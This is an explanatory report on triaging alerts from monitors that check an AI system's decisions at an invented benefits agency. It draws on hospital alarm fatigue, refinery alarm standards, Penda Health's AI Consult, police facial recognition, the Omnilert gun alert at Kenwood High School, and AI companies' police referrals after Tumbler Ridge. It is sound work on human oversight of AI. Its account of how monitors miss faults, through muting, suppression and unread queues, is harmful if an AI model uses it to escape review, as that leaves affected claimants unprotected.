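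The size of the effect is much less certain. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that the field lacks an agreed definition of alarm fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports a lack of evidence on how strongly alarm load and fatigue are related. The hospital studies measured speed and acceptance, so they don't show whether the catch rate of the agency's reviewers would fall to 65%, or at all. The agency has to measure that rate under each setting and find out whether tiredness or something else is causing the misses.

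### Benchmarks from control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants have numerical targets for alarms, partly because of an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Britain in 1994. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that alarms reached the operators faster than they could respond. Most of the 2,040 alarms were marked high priority, although many only gave information. The UK's Health and Safety Executive recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and said that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on the operator's response.

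The best-known targets for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. EEMUA 191 was first published in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The equipment maker ABB cites EEMUA's targets as less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another supplier, says that 12 alarms an hour is the most an operator can manage over the long term, according to both documents. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five.

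These targets have less scientific support than one might expect from such precise numbers. Emerson says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance* reports that students tested at different alarm rates performed the same at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and that alarms began to queue at 20. Professional operators were twice as fast as the students at the highest rate. In Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*, the engineer David Strobhar, who reported the research, said that ten in ten minutes was very conservative and that 20 to 25 might be possible in good conditions. In *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, he says there is still a breaking point, but it probably depends on the display and the operator's other tasks.

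Nobody has established similar targets for AI monitors, and the agency can't just adopt the control-room targets. If each review takes half an hour, 12 alerts an hour would give one reviewer six hours of work every hour. There should still be a limit on alerts per person, as in a control room, and it should hold in the worst hour as well as on average.

The agency's limit depends on its reviewing time. Setting A needs 585 hours of review a day and setting B needs 174. With only 200 hours available, reviewers could open 400 alerts a day. Under setting B, they would finish the queue and stop 120 faults. Under setting A, if they opened 400 of the 1,170 alerts at random, they would find about 62 faulty decisions, stop only 49 faults, and leave another 770 alerts unread every day. Opening the highest-scoring alerts first would avoid most of this loss, but the rest would go unread, so the agency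 would in practice have raised its threshold without admitting it.

### Reducing alerts without losing faults

Raising the threshold always means missing some faults, so it is better to begin by removing alerts that give reviewers no new information. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a project at a children's hospital that cut initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Safety outcomes, including emergency-team calls and transfers to intensive care, did not change. Philips sells patient monitors, and these events may be too rare to reveal a small loss of safety, but the size of the reduction suggests that many of the notifications were unnecessary.

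**Merging duplicates.** Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and almost a third of the drug alerts, repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. If a fixed rule, the tax comparison and a second model all flag the same miscounted payslip, the benefits agency should combine the three alerts into one that lists all the reasons. If a broken data feed affects 3,000 cases, staff need one alert about the feed, with the full list of cases attached so that someone can correct each decision afterwards.

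The software should merge alerts only when they concern the same decision and the same cause. Many hospitals use a cruder method and mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but precision would stay low. Tuttle and colleagues found that eight-hour muting lowered the model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because patients who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then silenced the more useful alerts closer to the illness. At the agency, muting a claimant's alerts for a week after a false alarm on Monday could hide a wrongful payment stop on Wednesday.

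Waiting briefly before sending an alert would prevent alarms that clear up by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Similarly, when a tax search fails, the agency's monitor could retry it for ten minutes before alerting anyone, if the time budget allows.

**Suppressing a known cause.** Suppose a supermarket chain prints holiday pay twice on its payslips, which causes 60 of setting B's 198 daily false alarms. Suppressing these alerts would raise precision from 43% to 52%. Staff should first review two days' worth, 120 in all. If they find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of such alerts are real. Below that rate, reviewing them is no longer worthwhile.

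The suppression should cover only this employer and this check, and it needs a named owner and an expiry date, perhaps two weeks away. Otherwise it will still be in place when the chain corrects its payslips and the system starts making a different mistake with them. Reviewers should keep checking a few of the suppressed alerts each day. They should also be able to look up the rest, because Stanton argues that attempts to reduce alarms have disappointed partly because they deprived operators of information.

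Before a new monitor goes live, the agency can run it on real decisions without sending its alerts to the normal queue. The Boston-area hospitals were running the new sepsis model this way when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. Two weeks is enough to show how many alerts arrive on an ordinary day and on the busiest day. By checking 200 of the silent alerts, staff can estimate the monitor's precision to within about seven percentage points. They must correct any faults they find in the decisions, because these affect real claimants.

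The monitor's catch rate takes longer to measure because it depends on faults found in the audit sample. Two weeks of audits at 200 a day will find only about 28 faults. If the monitor flagged 21 of them, its catch rate would be 75%, give or take 16 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish setting B from setting A with any confidence. After three months and about 180 faults, the margin would be roughly six points.

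An older monitor that already protects people should stay on during the trial. Wong and colleagues could not test both sepsis models silently at the same time, because the hospitals relied on the models' alerts for patient care. A silent trial can't show how reviewers will cope with the alerts. The agency should therefore go live in one office first and compare the reviewers' catch rate there with the rate before the change.

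## Sorting alerts by severity and urgency

Triage means sorting alerts by how serious and urgent they are, and sending each to the right person. With its monitor at setting B, the hypothetical benefits agency receives 348 alerts a day. Fewer than half reflect real faults, and nobody can tell which ones before opening them. In 60 of the 348 cases, someone could suffer grave harm within a working day. A reviewer who opened alerts in order of arrival might spend the morning on underpayments of a few euros while a family had no money for food.

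### Scoring an alert

The agency's software can score most alerts automatically from the fault table and the claimant's record. It needs five scores:

- severity, which is mild (a small sum or an inconvenience), serious (debt, or the loss of a legal right) or grave (loss of food, a home or physical safety)
- the time until the harm happens
- reversibility, meaning whether the agency could put things right afterwards
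- the number of people affected by the same cause
- confidence, which here means the monitor's estimate of the chance that the decision is faulty.

It is tempting to add the scores into a single number. But then a low probability could cancel out a grave harm, and a possible threat to someone's life could rank below a near-certain rounding error. A few fixed rules are safer, and staff can check them by hand:

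1. An alert is Urgent if grave harm could happen within one working day or has already begun.
2. It is Next-day if it involves any other grave harm, or serious harm within a month.
3. Everything else is Routine.
4. An alert moves up one tier if the agency could not undo the harm, or if at least 100 people are affected.
5. The chance of a fault can change an alert's place within its tier, but not the tier.

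If a score is missing, the software should assume the worse value. Reviewers can move an alert up whenever they like, but should record a reason for moving one down.

| Tier | Time limit for opening it | Who opens it | If nobody responds | Alerts a day (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | One hour | Duty senior reviewer, then the duty manager | The default action has already started, and stays in force | 60 |
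| Next-day | End of the next working day | Reviewer for that benefit, then the team leader | The default action starts when the limit passes | 180 |
| Routine | Ten working days | Any trained reviewer | The alert moves up to Next-day | 108 |

The one-hour limit comes from the time budget. When the system wrongly stops a payment at 10 a.m. on Thursday, the alert can wait at most two and a half hours, so a one-hour limit leaves some margin.

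A rota should name the duty reviewer for every hour, because people who share an inbox can each assume that a colleague has opened the alert. The choice of reviewer should also depend on the type of problem. Gaube and colleagues suggest that experts in the task review borderline cases while developers analyse how the system behaves over time. At the agency, a doubtful disability claim would go to a reviewer who knows that benefit, and an error repeated in 140 claims would go to an engineer.

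### What happens if nobody responds

Staff will sometimes miss the time limit on urgent alerts, because reviewers fall ill and some alerts arrive at night. Suppose they miss it on 5% of urgent alerts, or three a day. If 43% of those alerts are correct, as at setting B overall, about 39 people a month will be affected by a real and urgent fault that nobody looks at in time. The default action determines what happens to these people, so it is the most important part of the scheme. The agency can choose from three kinds of default.

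Holding the decision suits cases where it would take something away, such as a regular payment.

It is better to let the decision proceed when it helps the person, or when the possible harm is small and easy to repair. For example, a person should not have to wait for a whole payment because it might be four euros short.

Sometimes sending a decision and holding it for review are both harmful, as when the system refuses a claim from someone with no income. If the benefit rules allow it, the agency can instead choose a less harmful option, such as paying the claimant a small advance and sending the refusal so that she can appeal.

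A simple calculation shows when the advance is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the refusal is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong refusal would do, and *C* the money lost if the refusal was right. The advance does more good than harm on average when:

**p > C ÷ (C + H)**

With an advance of 150 euros and a harm of 5,000 euros, the threshold is about 3%. The calculation assumes that the advance prevents the whole harm. If it prevented only a tenth of it, the threshold would rise to 23%, still well below the average precision of 43%.

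For urgent alerts, the default action should start immediately. An advance payment takes four hours to process, so a reviewer who opens the alert within the hour can still cancel the payment if the refusal was right.

Defaults can also be misused or forgotten. A fraudster who learns which odd document triggers a hold could use it to keep payments coming, and an honest claimant could build up a debt during a long hold. The software should keep passing an unanswered alert to the next person on the list, even while the default protects the claimant. It should also count how often defaults run without a human response. If the number rises, the agency has too many alerts or too few reviewers.

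### Ten alerts from one Thursday

The table applies the rules to ten invented alerts. All of them concern one person or household except the seventh.

| Alert | Severity | Time until harm | Can the agency undo it? | Chance of a fault | Tier | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a family with no income, ignoring a disability certificate | Grave | Already begun | Partly | 60% | Urgent | Send the refusal and pay an advance |
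| 2. A letter due out today may reveal a woman's address to a violent former partner | Grave | One day | No | 3% | Urgent | Hold the letter |
| 3. Refuses a 16-year-old who applied alone and sleeps on a friend's sofa | Grave | Already begun | Partly | 40% | Urgent | Keep the claim open and pay an advance |
| 4. Sends tomorrow's payment, a claimant's only income, to a new bank account that may be a thief's | Grave | One day | Partly | 15% | Urgent | Pay into the old account |
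| 5. Case 48213: stops a wage earner's payment after counting one payslip twice | Serious | Weeks | Mostly | 80% | Next-day | Reinstate the payment |
| 6. Would stop the payment of someone with no other income, but is on hold | Grave | None during the hold | Partly | 35% | Next-day | Keep the hold and keep paying |
| 7. Pays 140 people three euros a week too little because of one new rent table | Mild | Months | Yes | 90% | Next-day | Return to the previous table |
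| 8. A refusal letter leaves out the deadline for appeals | Serious | Two months | No, once the deadline passes | 90% | Next-day | Send a standard letter that includes it |
| 9. Pays four euros a week too little | Mild | Months | Yes | 95% | Routine | Let the payment go out |
| 10. Pays 300 euros a month too much | Serious | Months | Partly | 50% | Routine | Pay the part that is not in doubt |

In the second alert, the monitor found only a rough match between the recipient's name and one in an old police report, so the letter was not already on hold. The letter is probably harmless, but it could lead to violence, and a day's delay would matter very little.

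The third alert should go to a caseworker trained to deal with children, because a general reviewer may not know when a minor can claim without a parent. Whether to tell child-protection services is a separate decision.

In the fourth case, holding the payment would stop a thief but leave the claimant with no money on Friday. Paying into the old account is usually better, though it fails if she has closed the account or a former partner controls it. The reviewer should therefore phone her on a number that was on file before the bank details changed.

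The sixth alert involves grave harm but can wait until the next day because the hold is already protecting the claimant. A good default can therefore reduce the number of alerts that need a fast human response.

The seventh alert would be Routine if it affected only one person. It ranks higher because 140 people are losing money and an engineer can correct the rent table once instead of having reviewers open 140 cases, although someone still has to pay each person the arrears they are owed.

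### Why confidence is a poor way to rank alerts

Many monitors sort their alerts by the estimated chance of a fault. In the table, this would put the four-euro underpayment first and the letter to the violent former partner last. This ranking fails even when the estimates are accurate, because it ignores how much harm a fault would do. A 95% chance of a 50-euro harm has an expected cost of 47.50 euros, while a 5% chance of a 5,000-euro harm has an expected cost of 250 euros.

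The AI system's own confidence can be even more misleading. The system got case 48213 wrong with 94% confidence, so a queue that began with its least confident decisions would leave that case near the end.

Reviewers can still use the chance of a fault to choose between similar alerts. If two families with no income have both been refused, the reviewer should start with the refusal that is more likely to be wrong.

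### How old alerts get stuck

Checking every alert takes the reviewers 174 hours a day. Suppose illness leaves only 150 hours a day, enough for 300 alerts. The reviewers open the 60 urgent and 180 next-day alerts first, which leaves time for 60 of the 108 routine ones. The other 48 stay in the queue. If the shortage lasts 20 working days, the queue grows to 960 alerts. At setting B's average precision, more than 400 of these point to real faults.

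If reviewers always choose the highest-scoring routine alerts, new alerts will keep pushing the low-scoring ones back, and some people will never get a review. Their harm grows while they wait, since a loss of four euros a week adds up to 208 euros in a year.

Within a tier, reviewers should usually open the alert with the nearest deadline first and, when deadlines are the same, the one most likely to involve a fault. Routine alerts move up when they reach their limit. The agency can also reserve a few hours each day for the oldest ones. Managers should watch the age of the oldest alert, because thousands of quick reviews can keep the average waiting time short while a few cases wait for months.

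Sorting alerts does not create more reviewing time. If the shortage lasts, the old routine alerts will fill the next-day tier and delay the cases there. The agency then has to find more reviewers or openly raise the threshold for mild faults.

### Green, yellow and red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training followed by a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult checks the officers' notes with a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o during the studies. AI Consult monitors people's decisions rather than an AI system's, but it also requires deciding which alerts should interrupt someone.

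In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), the model runs whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and replies in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the officer can ignore it. Red signals a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues, although she can still keep her decision.

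Penda changed the design during testing. The first version showed only red alerts. The team added yellow for problems that deserved attention but not an interruption, and the green tick because officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming. The team set the thresholds by giving the model examples of each colour. Missing vital signs still triggered red alerts, but incomplete medical histories triggered so many that the team made that rule more lenient.

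Penda gave the tool to about half its officers, chosen at random, and ran it silently for the others. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then made the alerts faster and more reliable, coached the officers, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

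Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then rated a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Visits in that group took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the other group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The colours matched the physicians' ratings fairly well. Treatment errors occurred in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow, and 34% where it was green. Even the green group had many errors by the standards of these physicians, who often disagreed with one another. For medical tests, the colour made no clear difference.

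Two patients in the study died after visits in which the tool had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the silent group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen. The infant's alerts recommended giving oxygen, but early in the rollout alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda could not determine whether the officer had seen them. Because an alert may be sorted into the right tier and still not be seen, the agency should log when each one appears on a reviewer's screen.

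Middle-tier alerts can also involve grave harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a yellow alert led a clinical officer to examine an infant more closely, and she heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. Officers are free to ignore yellow alerts, so someone should regularly check a random sample of the ones they ignore.

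A later trial that focused on patients' health was less encouraging. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no significant benefit, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

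An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the 2025 study, in which Penda coached its staff. For the benefits agency, the clock on an alert should stop only when the reviewer has corrected the decision or recorded a reason for leaving it, not when the reviewer clicks "acknowledge".

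Reviewers also need to be able to reject bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, before Penda introduced the colours. The tool made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes.

### When false alarms fall on some groups more than others

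Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% for the 400 claimants a day who send foreign-language documents and about 0.9% for everyone else. The total is still 198 false alarms a day, but about 20 of them, or 10%, fall on a group that makes up 2% of claimants. If an alert leads to a hold or a request for more documents, these people wait longer and answer more questions even though their cases are in order.

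Only 13% of alerts about this group are correct, compared with 45% for everyone else. Reviewers may learn to dismiss these alerts and miss the group's real faults. The extra checks will also uncover more faults in this group than in others because reviewers look there more often. If engineers then train the monitor on the reviewed cases, it will flag the group even more.

The random audit sample avoids this distortion, so the agency should use it to compare false-alarm rates between groups. It can then fix the cause, which here might be a poor translation tool. Until it does, the default for these alerts should not make the claimant wait.

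### Police facial recognition

With live facial recognition, police have only moments to judge an alert. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist and raises an alert if two faces are similar enough. An officer then decides whether to stop the person. If nobody responds, the person walks on, which is the less harmful default for someone the software has mistaken for a suspect.

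London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The force's more recent statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, counts 12 false alerts "last year", none of which led to an arrest, and more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. A trial of fixed cameras in Croydon led to more than 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

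Ten false alerts among three million faces is a rate of 0.0003%. As a share of alerts rather than faces, false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South East Londoner. Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

The force says that trained officers review every alert before acting. The BBC reports that four of the ten people wrongly matched were not stopped, which suggests that this review prevented at most four of ten mistaken stops. Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the review does not catch every false match.

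A mistaken stop can be serious even without an arrest. The South East Londoner describes how officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after software wrongly matched him. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, which were better evidence than the match. Thompson challenged the force's policy, but a court found that it complied with human rights law.

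Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force says the imbalance is not statistically significant, given the small sample. A simple calculation shows that chance is a plausible explanation only if close to half of the people scanned were Black, so the claim depends on where the police put the cameras. Outside London, Essex Police paused its use of the technology after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the British data-protection regulator.

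Other objections would remain even if every match were correct. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) questions the scanning's legal basis, transparency and effect on Black and brown communities. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) calls the scanning mass surveillance and says most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, the operator needs to see why someone is on the watchlist as well as whether the faces match.

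The benefit also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. The software produced one false match, and the trial did not lead directly to any arrests. The false-alarm rate per face was slightly lower than in the London force's deployments.

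### Having two people confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" a remote biometric identification match, according to the text in AESIA's guide, so one operator's judgement would not be enough. The rule does not bind British police, and lawmakers can exempt police forces in the EU.

Whether the checkers work separately matters a great deal. If each wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false matches will be accepted by both. If the second checker can see that the first has said yes, or both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figure could stay close to 10%.

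A second check also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, about 90% will pass both checks. It takes longer too, which is a problem when the suspect is walking past a camera but matters much less when the benefits agency is reviewing a claim. The agency could require two reviewers before it accuses a claimant of fraud, and hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

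## Deciding when to contact police, family or emergency services

The hardest alerts to handle suggest that someone may be about to die. At the invented benefits agency, a claimant might write on a form that he will kill himself if his payments stop, or that he is coming to the office with a knife. A reviewer then has to decide whether to call an ambulance, the police or a relative. Other urgent alerts have a default action that protects people until a reviewer responds, but these have no safe default. People may die if nobody calls, but a call made without good reason may lead armed officers to confront a person who has done nothing.

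Needless police responses and failures to alert police have both happened recently. In Maryland, police pointed guns at a schoolboy because of an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. In British Columbia, a ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting eight months after OpenAI had banned the user's account and decided not to tell police.

### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera images for guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department review each alert. They either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

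On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent out an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
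| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos bag.

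Human review had quickly led to the alert being cancelled, but 11 minutes later the principal still believed it was live. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the cancellation text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

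The district told investigators that it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it supplied no attendance logs, so they couldn't confirm this. They also found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. (Not all the others were necessarily mistakes, since a camera might correctly detect a police officer's own gun.)

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white boys, which no one could determine by examining the software.

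The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* describes another of the inspector general's findings, that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations, retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and told principals to take any concerns directly to senior officials. Most of these measures depend on people remembering a procedure while they think a child may have a gun. Switching to the app could help more if it always shows whether an alert is still active.

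On 17 November 2026, Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege that the school system had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, 2026). They also allege that the software reported 90% confidence that the bag was a gun, that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it, and that the principal then sent the school's officer a screenshot of the cancelled alert (Bot Mutiny, *Maryland Students Sue Omnilert, Baltimore County Over AI Gun Alert*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the students' fear. The students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations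 and training staff.

### Making sure a cancellation arrives

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they told about it. A screenshot of the alert makes this difficult because it doesn't update, but a link to a live page would show the current status. The page should display "cancelled" across the image so that people who enlarge it still see the message.

The police dispatcher is the last person who can easily stop a mistaken response. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, long enough for a dispatcher to check the alert with the safety department. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends entering cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling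 officers when a call began with an AI alert. The officers at Kenwood were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, and nothing in that report indicated that software might have made a mistake.

A school could also send unverified alerts only to the people who review them. The Kenwood principal would then have received nothing that evening. But in a real shooting, the people in the building would be warned up to two minutes later, so a school might reasonably prefer to warn them at once. A school that does this has to make recipients confirm that they have seen a cancellation, and phone those who don't. Staff can test this in a drill by sending a practice alert, cancelling it a minute later, and after ten minutes asking every recipient whether the alert is still active.

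### The decision not to call police before Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. Management decided that the messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

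On 10 February 2026, the same person, by then 18, attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge. The shooting killed eight people and wounded at least 25. OpenAI had already scheduled a meeting with provincial officials for the next day. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to British Columbia's government, the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker at that meeting, and asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) the day after it.

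On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. She explained that the company had worked with mental-health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier to make its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a means and a time before OpenAI would consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

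"Several months" before the letter would put the change before the attack, but O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the older, stricter criteria. A company that loosens its threshold should re-examine recent cases that fell just below the old one, or the change will protect only people threatened by future users. The second account also shows that a ban achieves little by itself. It removes someone from the service without making them less dangerous, and can leave the company knowing less about what happens next.

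British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible but hard to judge from outside. The police would have received the information eight months before the attack, and what they could have done depends on what the messages contained and what else they knew. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that refusal as described by the province's attorney general. OpenAI is also contesting a provincial order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether managers misapplied a sensible threshold or correctly applied one that was too strict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April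 for the harm it had suffered (Fortune, 2026).

### What companies have reported since

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context, including earlier behaviour. They refer the most worrying cases for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

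OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The number therefore can't show whether the new threshold is better than the old one. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing outcomes.

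These referrals are separate from government requests for user data. Governments made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. If those numbers are typical, OpenAI now volunteers information about dangerous users far more often than governments make emergency requests for it.

In one of the two examples OpenAI cited, a referral may have saved a child's life but also had serious consequences for the person reported. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received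 the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see what he was responding to.

Anthropic reported two Claude users to American police in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reconstructs both cases. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September, police had not arrested or charged him.

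Six weeks later, early on a Saturday, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she added that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge.

In the San Francisco case, more than three and a half days passed between the threat and the report. It isn't clear whether the monitor, the reviewers or the weekend caused the delay. A company that reports only imminent dangers needs to report them within hours, including on weekends.

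Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies permit disclosure to prevent serious harm without specifying who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. Users can't find out by asking the chatbot either. He describes a November 2026 study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who put such questions to several models. Two versions of Claude answered that they had no way to report a conversation, which leaves open what Anthropic's staff might do. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that human moderators would review threats of violence in real time, but the terms of service for a preview of ERNIE allow but do not require Baidu to review conversations.

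### Contacting a friend or a parent

When users may harm themselves, someone they know may be able to help more than the police. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult user name another adult for this purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names the contact in advance, and the feature becomes active only if that person accepts within a week.
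2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a link to expert guidance. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

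Parents can receive alerts too, if they have linked their account to their teenager's. The table compares these arrangements with a police referral.

| | Police referral | Trusted Contact | Alert to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Imminent and credible risk to others | Serious risk of self-harm by an adult | Possible acute distress; since July 2026, also an account closed over violence |
| User warned first? | OpenAI describes no warning | Yes | OpenAI describes no warning |
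| What the recipient learns | OpenAI gives no list | The general reason | Only what a parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
| User's choice | None | Can decline, change or remove the contact | Applies only to linked accounts |

Warning the user before contacting anyone works well for self-harm. The person can then ask for help directly, and the reviewers might learn that the monitor misunderstood a song lyric. The warning could also lead the user to close the conversation and say nothing more. With a threat against someone else, a warning could give the user time to hide a weapon or prompt them to attack sooner, which is a good reason to contact police without one.

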